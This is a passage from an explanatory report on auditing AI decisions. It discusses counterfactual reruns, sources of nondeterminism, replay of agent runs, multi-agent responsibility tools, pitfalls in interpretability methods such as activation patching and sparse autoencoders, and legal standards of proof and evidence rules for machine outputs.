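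Group figures can also mislead if the people in a dispute differ from the people in the study. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the 2 extra deaths are 12.5 per cent of the deaths with the drug. Outside the experiment, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100 per cent, ignoring sampling error.

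An auditor who can rerun the rejected applicant's own file with the change doesn't have to estimate her chances from a group. The auditor can check whether the applicant is one of the 200 who would have been accepted or one of the 100 who would still have been rejected.

### Whether anyone can verify a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about models remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They follow Pearl's three-step procedure for answering counterfactual questions, in which the investigator infers the hidden factors behind the recorded run, changes the variable of interest, and computes the outcome with the hidden factors held fixed. In their view, standard activation patching performs only the second step, because researchers lack a structural model for the other two.

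This is too pessimistic for a screener that turns a résumé into a score by fixed arithmetic. The network's own computations supply the structural model, as they do for Halpern's definition. The input and the weights completely determine the score, whereas a patient's hidden factors include genes and exposures that nobody recorded. An auditor who has the input and weights can therefore answer the counterfactual question by changing k in the applicant's own run and computing the new score, and a second auditor with the same files can check the answer. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide, but the two coincide here.

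Their objection is stronger when a claim goes beyond the recorded numbers. For example, the claim "She would have passed if the model had not considered her unreliable" requires evidence that some direction represents unreliability, and a rerun can't supply that. The objection also applies when the operator has not recorded everything that determined the output.

### Random choices and rounding

Many systems choose their words partly at random. The model computes a probability for each possible token, and the software draws one. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the two steps by writing the choice as

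next token = the token with the largest value of (score + noise),

where the noise comes from a particular probability distribution. Once the noise is fixed, so is the text. An operator who stores the noise can later edit the model and repeat the run with the same random part. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with a changed prompt instead of a changed component, to generate alternative versions of students' writing.

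If nobody stored the sampling noise, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can infer it from the text, but many noise values fit the same text, so the result is a range of possible alternatives. The method also assumes a particular sampling procedure. This matters because two procedures can produce identical probabilities before and after every edit and still imply different answers about what would have happened in one run.

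Suppose a screener chooses between "reject", "hold" and "advance" by drawing a number from 0 to 1. The probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and neutralising a component changes them to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The number drawn was 0.2, which gave "reject". If the software assigns ranges in the order reject, hold, advance, the same number gives "hold" after the edit, because "hold" now covers 0.1 to 0.6. If the order is reject, advance, hold, it gives "advance", which now covers 0.1 to 0.5. The auditor therefore needs the sampling code as well as the random number to work out what the screener would have decided in this case.

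Always choosing the most probable token removes the random draw, but commercial services can still give different answers to the same question, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. This happens because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips add numbers in different orders depending on how many requests they process together. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect a result. The type and number of chips can also change it, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

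Differences this small would not matter to an applicant whose score falls from +0.8 to −0.4. They could matter if an applicant's score is almost exactly at the threshold, or if a model writes a long assessment and two possible next tokens are nearly tied, because one different token can change everything after it.

Operators can prevent these differences by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35 per cent for a system that does this. The system also lets users repeat random sampling by setting a seed for each request.

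### Long runs with outside tools

An AI agent works in steps and uses tools such as search or email, so its outputs also depend on what those tools return. If an edit leads the agent to send a query it didn't send in the original run, the log contains no reply to that query, so the auditor needs a working copy of the outside systems as they were at that moment.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated retail back office in which a failed agent run can be replayed with one action changed. They took 62 failed runs, restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced the action and let the same agent continue five times. They also ran five continuations that repeated the original action and subtracted their success rate, so that a lucky second attempt did not count as a repair. Of the 13 models tested at choosing the replacement, the best raised the success rate by 51.3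 percentage points over this baseline. The software checks that every earlier observation matches the record byte for byte, which works because the simulation itself contains no randomness. A successful repair does not necessarily identify the earliest cause of the failure.

Restoring a state can fail without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a simulation whose tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies contained identical data, and five copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved data did not include how far the random-number generator had advanced, and saving that position removed every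 divergence. Comparing restored copies only with one another is therefore not an adequate check. The test used a fixed sequence of correct actions instead of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so it doesn't show how often such errors would mislead an investigation.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also distinguish between changing what an agent reads and changing what happened. If an agent sends a customer the wrong refund and later makes a second mistake, deleting the record of the refund from the agent's history tests only the effect of reading about it, because the agent still sent the money. To test the refund's whole effect, the auditor has to restart the run from a point before the agent sent it.

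If exact replay is impossible, the auditor can continue the run from the restored state many times with new random draws. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this method to measure how editing a step shifts the distribution of outcomes, though Shah has so far validated it only on synthetic examples. The results are still rates, but they describe this case instead of a population.

Suppose an agent wrongly cancelled an order. When an auditor reruns it from a restored state, it cancels the order in 90 of 100 continuations, and in 30 of 100 with one component neutralised. Tian and Pearl's formula puts the probability that the component was a but-for cause of the original cancellation between (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 67 per cent, and 0.7/0.9, or 78 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. This assumes that the restored state matches the original one.

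### What to preserve for a later investigation

Each of these failures points to something that the developer or the operator has to keep:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights and the code that runs them | The auditor tests a later version of the model |
| Everything the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | The rerun starts from a different input |
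| The sampling code, its settings and the random numbers or the generator's exact position | A new draw changes the output without any edit |
| The chip type, number format and order of arithmetic | Rounding reverses a close decision |
| Tool replies and a restorable copy of the systems the agent could change | The run cannot continue after a new action |
| The original outputs, scores and decision threshold | Nobody can check the rerun against the original |

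The auditor should first repeat the run without any edit and compare it with the original record. If the two match, an edit can explain any later difference. The operator doesn't need to store every activation, because an exact rerun computes them again.

In the screener case, the developer may hold the weights while the employer holds the résumé and the decision, so both have to preserve what they hold. If the developer deletes an old version of the model, auditors can still use the remaining logs to see what it decided, but they can't run experiments on its components.

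### Harm involving several agents

When several agents contribute to a harm, the auditor also needs to know who sent which instruction. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that records this and uses the record to assign responsibility. Each message includes its author's digital signature, its content, references to the messages it acts on, and the effect its author intended. The system seals the messages in batches so that later changes are detectable.

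After a harm, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, to handle preemption. It then grades the remaining causes using a later version of Halpern's definition and his degree of responsibility, and checks each one by rerunning the events without it. An agent's failure to take a required action can also count as a cause. Audita separately determines whether each agent breached a duty, so an agent can be a cause without being culpable.

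Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving arithmetic problems, and inserted some of the faults deliberately. Between 95 and 98 per cent of the failures had joint causes, in which one agent made an error and another, whose duty was to combine the answers correctly, let it through. Du and Chen measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589, compared with 0.159 for the version of Audita that did not see the right answers. However, they defined the correct division using duties and degrees of responsibility, as Audita does, so the comparison favours their method. Without its rules on duty, Audita's error was 0.408.

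In 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit, Audita identified none, while the language-model judges always named someone, even though the prompt included "none" as a possible answer.

These results depend on replay. When Du and Chen used old logs that they could not rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, below the 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language-model judges. Commercially hosted models allow only statistical checks. Audita also can't detect agents influencing one another outside the recorded channel. The tests used simulated incidents, some based on reports of real robot accidents.

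Du and Chen also changed the standard of duty while keeping the causal findings fixed, and the verdict on culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. Suppose one agent scores a résumé wrongly and a second passes the score to the employer. If the second agent could have stopped the rejection, both agents are but-for causes of it. The second agent is culpable if its duty was to check the score, but not if its duty was only to forward it. Rerunning the case can settle the causal question, but someone has to specify the duty separately, so an audit report that names a culpable agent should state which duty it applied.

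## Rival explanations and whether two auditors would agree

Two auditors who rerun the same files should agree on whether changing component k would have changed a decision. Developers usually claim more, such as that k detects career gaps or belongs to a circuit that penalises them. Two competent auditors can describe the same network differently, and both may have experiments that support their description.

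An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals. The term comes from statistics. Someone told only that two whole numbers add up to 5 can't tell whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4, however often the sum is repeated. The same problem would arise in the résumé screener if every test résumé with a career gap also came from an applicant over 50. The claims "k responds to gaps" and "k responds to age" would then fit the results equally well. More résumés of the same kind wouldn't help separate the two claims, but one from a young applicant with a gap would. Other rivals are harder to separate because they predict the same results on all the tests that researchers normally run.

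### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough for them to check every candidate. They trained the networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. More than one procedure computes XOR:

| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
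|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two procedures both check whether exactly one of A and B is true. One works out "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 when the first is true and the second is false. The other works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 when either is true. They give the same answer to every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but experiments on their intermediate steps might.

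Researchers search for explanations in two ways. Some find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for where the network might carry it out. Both approaches left many candidates in a network trained on XOR, where Méloux and colleagues counted 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error and 159 perfect mappings between an algorithm and the network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. A series of posts on the same problem, *how far can observation take us*, reports that comparing circuits by their inputs and outputs is not enough to choose among them, even on inputs far from the training data.

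Nobody can list every candidate explanation in a large language model, so the counts do not carry over. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that serves the purpose. That standard is reasonable for a review before release, but less suitable for a dispute about one rejection, where the auditor has to say which reason led to it.

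### An edit that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change the output as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The input affects the output only through the third number. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output but is always 0.

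One run has x = 1 and another has x = 5, so their hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output to 5. Patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead gives (3, 2, 1), by the formula for editing a single direction, and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second edit works only because it moves h₂ away from 0, which never happens in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, since the output alone makes the direction seem to carry the input.

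They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the task of supplying the right one of two names. The model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran an automated search for a direction in that MLP which would switch the position, and compared it with a direction in the running sum after layer 8. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's margin in favour of the right name:

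| What they patched | Fall in the margin | Fall after dropping the part with no route to the output |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% (a small rise) | not applicable |
| One direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction looked important by itself, but patching the whole MLP did not reduce the margin. The direction in the running sum kept most of its effect in the stricter test, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful account of what the model does.

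Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the stricter test to h₃, which everyone agrees is the correct direction in the small network, and its effect fell from 4 to 0.8. That figure depends on scaling. If the experimenter rescales the remaining direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both h₃ and the misleading direction pass the test. Either way, the test can't identify the correct direction in this network.

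Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because patching MLP directions changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin, since a component can matter even if it can't change the answer on its own.

An auditor can use the experiment without deciding whether "illusion" is the right word for the result. The patch shows that the MLP direction can influence the answer. It doesn't show that the MLP supplied the position in the original run, and the result of patching the whole MLP suggests that it did not. Two directions in the MLP might instead normally cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely in so many layers. A developer who reports a patch to one direction should therefore also report a patch to the whole component.

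### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Many developers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list called a dictionary. With x for an activation, dᵢ for the direction of feature i, fᵢ for its strength on this input and b for a constant,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Most of the strengths are zero on any one input. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, m, and this choice affects which features appear.

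*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square needs two features. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Training penalises the use of many features at once, which favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

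To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already captured. They then trained another autoencoder on the features, which broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

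Suppose a career gap adds 0.3 to the rejection score of any applicant, man or woman. Two auditors could both measure this correctly and still report different causes. One uses a small dictionary with separate features for gaps and for gender, and reports that the gap feature added 0.3 and gender added nothing. The other uses a larger dictionary with features for "woman with a gap" and "man with a gap", and reports that the first of these added 0.3 to a woman's score. The feature for men adds the same amount, but a reader who saw only the result for the woman could mistake it for evidence of sex discrimination.

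Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct dictionary of features exists, and advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. This flexibility is convenient, but in an audit a developer could use it to pick the dictionary with the least embarrassing labels. The audit report should list the sizes the developer tried and whether the finding held in each.

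### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A developer might claim that the screener first checks for a licence, then checks for three years' experience, and rejects anyone who lacks either. Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction offers a way to test this. The researcher maps each step of the algorithm to part of the network's activations. They then copy the "licence" value from an applicant who has one into the run of an applicant who doesn't, and check whether the network's decision matches the algorithm's after the same swap. The score is the share of swaps in which the decisions match.

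Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network matches any algorithm perfectly on this test, under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations, and that every possible output has some activation that leads to it. A flexible enough map can identify which input produced an activation, then select another activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. With such a map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

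Experiments on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, confirmed this. With flexible maps, the random models matched an algorithm for the two-names task in 100 per cent of swaps.

Most studies avoid the problem by using only simple, linear maps. But there is evidence that models store some concepts in more complicated ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They did find that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score, so an auditor can treat a high score with a simple map as stronger evidence than the same score with a complex one.

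An untrained network is also a useful control. If the developer's procedure finds the licence-then-experience algorithm in a copy of the screener with random weights, the finding is worthless. Lan and colleagues include checks of this kind in their proposed audit guidelines. According to *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, methods that search for circuits by switching off parts of a network can also "find" circuits that the original model did not contain.

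### Two peer-reviewed accounts of one mechanism

Lan and colleagues describe two papers, from 2023 and 2024, that proposed competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Both had passed peer review and looked credible. In 2025 a third paper put the two explanations into a common framework and found that each was partly right, but that their results could not be compared directly because they came from different methods.

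An auditor who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no warning. Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's experiments support its conclusion, but seldom repeat the analysis with another method. Lan and colleagues want researchers to post replications, criticisms and failed attempts on a shared platform, and to record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. This would help more with well-known public models than with a private screener that only the developer and one auditor have examined.

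### One model and 15,840 ways to analyse it

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often two analysts would disagree if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different settings. The study concerns technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, in which providers of high-risk systems have to describe how those systems work. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the two-names task, took every setting from published software, and fixed the plan before running the main experiment.

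| Choice the analyst makes | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantity that the search for a circuit uses | 7 |
| Method of removing connections | 7 |
| Altered inputs for comparison (used by 5 of the 7 removal methods) | 4 |
| Measure of how well a circuit performs | 4 |
| Performance threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 |

These choices give 18,480 settings. One of the seven search quantities crashed the software every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the performance threshold in 8,279 of those (52.3 per cent). The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit.

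A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. The statement said whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it involved. Nine different statements came out:

| Statement | Share of the 7,561 settings |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
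| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| The other six together | 21.7% |

Two randomly chosen settings led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The two most common statements contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. In the median pair of circuits, only 4 per cent of the connections in the two circuits combined appeared in both.

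A regulator might hope to solve this by prescribing one of the settings. Mahale tested that by comparing only settings that shared a given choice:

| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Method of removing connections | 70.1% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| Size of the circuit, with only the layers in the statement | 27.1% |

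Circuit size made by far the largest difference. The 27 per cent figure is an average, and results differed sharply between large and small circuits. Among circuits of 5,000 connections, every setting gave the same statement, and the same was true among those of 10,000. At each smaller size, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs differed. The network has 32,491 connections in all, so the circuits that agreed included roughly a sixth to a third of it and do little to narrow down where the behaviour comes from.

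The circuits still did better than chance. Mahale found that their statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, against 42.3 per cent for randomly drawn circuits of the same size. Without the control for size, the random circuits looked more stable than the real ones, at 67.7 per cent against 73.2, because a large random circuit touches every component and can produce only one statement. The method therefore detects something real about the model, but not reliably enough for two analysts to file the same statement.

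The figures come from one small model and one task, so it is unknown how far they apply beyond this case. Settings that failed to produce a circuit were discarded, and these were unevenly spread. Only 13 of 3,960 settings failed under one measure of performance, while 3,083 failed under another. The first measure therefore accounts for 52 per cent of the results instead of the intended 25 per cent. Mahale has planned a smaller version on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper was published in August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

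### The filability rule

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is stable enough to file. The provider lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs the analysis under each one, and counts the resulting statements. With π* for the share of the commonest statement and α for the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate, the statement is "filable" if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

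Suppose a provider runs ten analyses of the résumé screener, and each one places the response to career gaps in early, middle or late layers:

| Results of ten analyses | Commonest share | Pairs that differ | Filable at α = 10%? | Filable at α = 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 early, 1 late | 90% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| 8 early, 2 late | 80% | 36% | No | Yes |
| 6 early, 3 late, 1 middle | 60% | 60% | No | No |

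The third column counts pairs of analyses. Ten analyses form 45 pairs, and in the second row 8 × 2 = 16 of them, or 36 per cent, pair an "early" with a "late". A statement can therefore pass at a tolerance of 20 per cent even though two analysts picked at random would disagree more than a third of the time. A regulator who cares about agreement between two auditors should consider the share of pairs that disagree when choosing the tolerance.

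Mahale's most common statement reached 41.1 per cent, far below the 80 per cent that even the loosest tolerance required. A much vaguer version, written for people affected by a decision, had only two possible statements. It reached 72.9 per cent, which was also below the threshold.

The rule is practical because the regulator does not have to decide which setting is correct. However, the provider draws up the list of settings and could leave out those that give awkward results, although Mahale requires a citation for each one included. The settings can also all agree on a wrong answer if they share the same flaw, such as patching a direction that the model does not normally use. The rule works best as a minimum requirement that a statement has to meet before an auditor considers whether it is true.

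### Whether different circuits can be one mechanism

Two circuits may share few connections and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* when they studied copying. In the copying task, a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers grouped words by their frequency in the training data and extracted circuits for each group from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Including repeat extractions and a mixed group, they had 75 circuits.

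Makou and colleagues' tests suggest that the circuits for different groups of words perform the same computation, although the circuits appeared specialised. Those for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits for the same group overlapped slightly more than circuits for different groups. But connections found only for one group helped on the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections that most groups shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between groups also pointed to a shared computation. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and the methods found two mechanisms in those models.

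If the same is true of Mahale's circuits, much of the disagreement is about which of several equivalent circuits the software happened to find. Mahale answers that the circuits in that study did not behave alike. For each prompt, Mahale recorded whether each circuit chose the right name. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but most of this was chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

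κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated circuits that are each right on 70 per cent of prompts will both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of them by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. The average kappa between Mahale's circuits was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helps predict which ones another got right.

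This answer is weaker than it looks, because many of the circuits barely performed the task. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51 per cent accurate, close to guessing between two names. Circuits with near-chance accuracy will disagree whether or not the model has a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues' circuits had at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Makou and colleagues also tested a search method from the same family as Mahale's. On their copying task, it produced circuits with only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for their own method at the same sizes. However, Mahale's most accurate circuits, at about 95 per cent, still made largely different mistakes.

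The two studies are therefore compatible. Good circuits for one behaviour may be interchangeable, while common software with defensible settings often produces poor ones. In either case, an auditor cannot put both a statement that names early layers and one that names late layers in the same file. Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select. They also warn that researchers often test a circuit generously, by leaving all of its components' outgoing connections intact instead of only the selected ones. This raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so the auditor needs to know which test the developer used.

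### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Each of these problems arises when a condition that a method relies on does not hold. Such conditions are called identification assumptions, and economists routinely state them when they claim that one thing caused another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same. They list what the main methods assume, and an auditor can check at least some of it:

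| Method | Assumptions that Lin and Liu name | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components include every causal route; the patch does not open a dormant route; the output measure captures the behaviour in question | Patch the whole component as well as the direction |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own; they cannot be split further; each represents one concept; none that matters is missing | Repeat with other dictionary sizes |
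| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds when either is changed; the search found a real match and not an artefact | Run the search on an untrained network |
| Probing with ablation | The information sits in a small part of the network; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept being tested | Train a new probe after the ablation |

Lin and Liu looked for such statements in published work. In ten papers chosen to cover the main methods, one coder found no section devoted to identification assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no such section. Depending on how strictly they applied the rules, the coders judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers offered a performance score instead of an argument for why the result supported a causal claim.

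The result for the 30 papers is weaker evidence than it first appears. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper had a dedicated section. They also often disagreed about how much a paper disclosed, with raw agreement of 57 per cent and a kappa of 0.26. Lin and Liu reply that this disagreement shows how unclear the papers are, but it could equally reflect unclear coding rules. The search of the main text in ten papers is better evidence, though the sample is small and they picked it deliberately.

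A missing section also doesn't mean the researchers ignored the issue. The 2022 study of GPT-2's naming circuit has no such section, but its researchers tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it was not.

Lin and Liu want every paper to say whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, and list its assumptions with reasons for believing them. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. For the screener, a developer might write: "Component k caused this rejection by responding to the career gap. We assume that our patch opened no dormant route. To test this, we patched all of k and got the same result as patching its gap direction. If the assumption is wrong, k could influence rejections but may not have done so here." A second auditor could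 then repeat the patch and dispute a specific assumption. Lin and Liu concede that such statements could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that a named result could overturn.

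## Standards of proof and how often internal evidence has been right

A developer can state every assumption behind a claim about a model's internal mechanisms and still be wrong. Before acting on the claim, an auditor needs to know how probable it has to be and how often the method behind it has been right when its answers could be checked.

### Three standards and the cost of each error

A standard of proof sets how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it. American courts use three main standards. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim is more likely true than false. Some civil decisions with graver consequences, such as committing someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, require clear and convincing evidence, which means the claim is highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Only the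 preponderance standard has an agreed numerical threshold, a probability above 50 per cent.

The standards differ because the two possible errors do not always cost the same. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

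| Decision | Assumed costs | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release because the model may be dangerous | Clearing a dangerous model is 9 times as bad as delaying a safe one | 10% |
| Order a developer to pay compensation | Wrongly blaming the developer is as bad as wrongly excusing it | 50% |
| Ban a developer from the market | Wrongly blaming the developer is 3 times as bad as wrongly excusing it | 75% |
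| Convict someone of a crime | Convicting an innocent person is 10 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one | 91% |

The criminal ratio follows the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The other ratios are invented, but they show why the same evidence can justify one decision but not another. Under these ratios, a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective would justify a delay, but not an order to pay compensation. A regulator who assigned blame based on a 10 per cent chance of guilt could punish nine innocent developers for every guilty one.

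The calculation changes when a developer offers internal evidence that a model is safe. With the costs in the first row, an auditor should clear the model only if it is at least 90 per cent likely to be safe. A method can therefore be reliable enough to justify suspecting a model but not to clear it. The audit's rules determine who must supply the evidence.

A claim with several parts needs a probability for the whole. Suppose an auditor is 99 per cent sure that changing component k reverses an applicant's rejection, and 70 per cent sure of each of two further claims: that k responds to career gaps and not to something else, and that the patch did not activate a dormant route. If the three judgments are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 49 per cent. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem. It arises in court because judges usually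 tell jurors to apply the standard of proof to each element of a case separately. An auditor who did the same could accept an explanation that is probably false.

### Admissibility and sufficiency

In a trial, the judge first decides whether a piece of evidence is admissible, meaning that the jury may hear it. Whether the evidence proves the claim is the question of sufficiency. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal evidence rules, explained in a May report that judges decide most questions of admissibility by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

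Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Rulemakers wrote the preponderance standard into the rule in 2023 because many courts had been treating its requirements as questions of weight, which leaves jurors to decide how much a doubtful method should count.

In a civil case, the judge asks whether the method is probably reliable, and the jury asks whether the claim is probably true. A probe that reads gender from a screener's activations with 95 per cent accuracy might satisfy the judge, but it would not show the jury that the screener used gender. The standard for relevance is lower still, since evidence only has to change the probability of a fact that matters to the case. Auditors are not bound by courtroom rules, but they can still report separately on whether a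 method is reliable and whether its result establishes the developer's claim.

### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The original draft, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

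The rule is not in force. In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal and redrafted it. The new version refers to artificial intelligence instead of machine-generated evidence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

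An expert would normally present a patching result in court, so Rule 702 would cover it. The draft of Rule 707 is more relevant to activation-to-text tools, which are themselves AI systems that describe the activations of the model under study or answer questions about them. A developer who submitted such a description without an expert would be offering one AI system's analysis of another.

The committee's draft note on the rule says that when nobody can explain how a system works, a court should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable, although validation studies with a low error rate can overcome this. The note also recommends considering whether the validation took place in circumstances similar to the case, whether anyone can reproduce the output from the system's records, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested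 the system. An auditor can already ask these questions about an activation-to-text tool, even if the rule never takes effect.

### Internal methods under the *Daubert* factors

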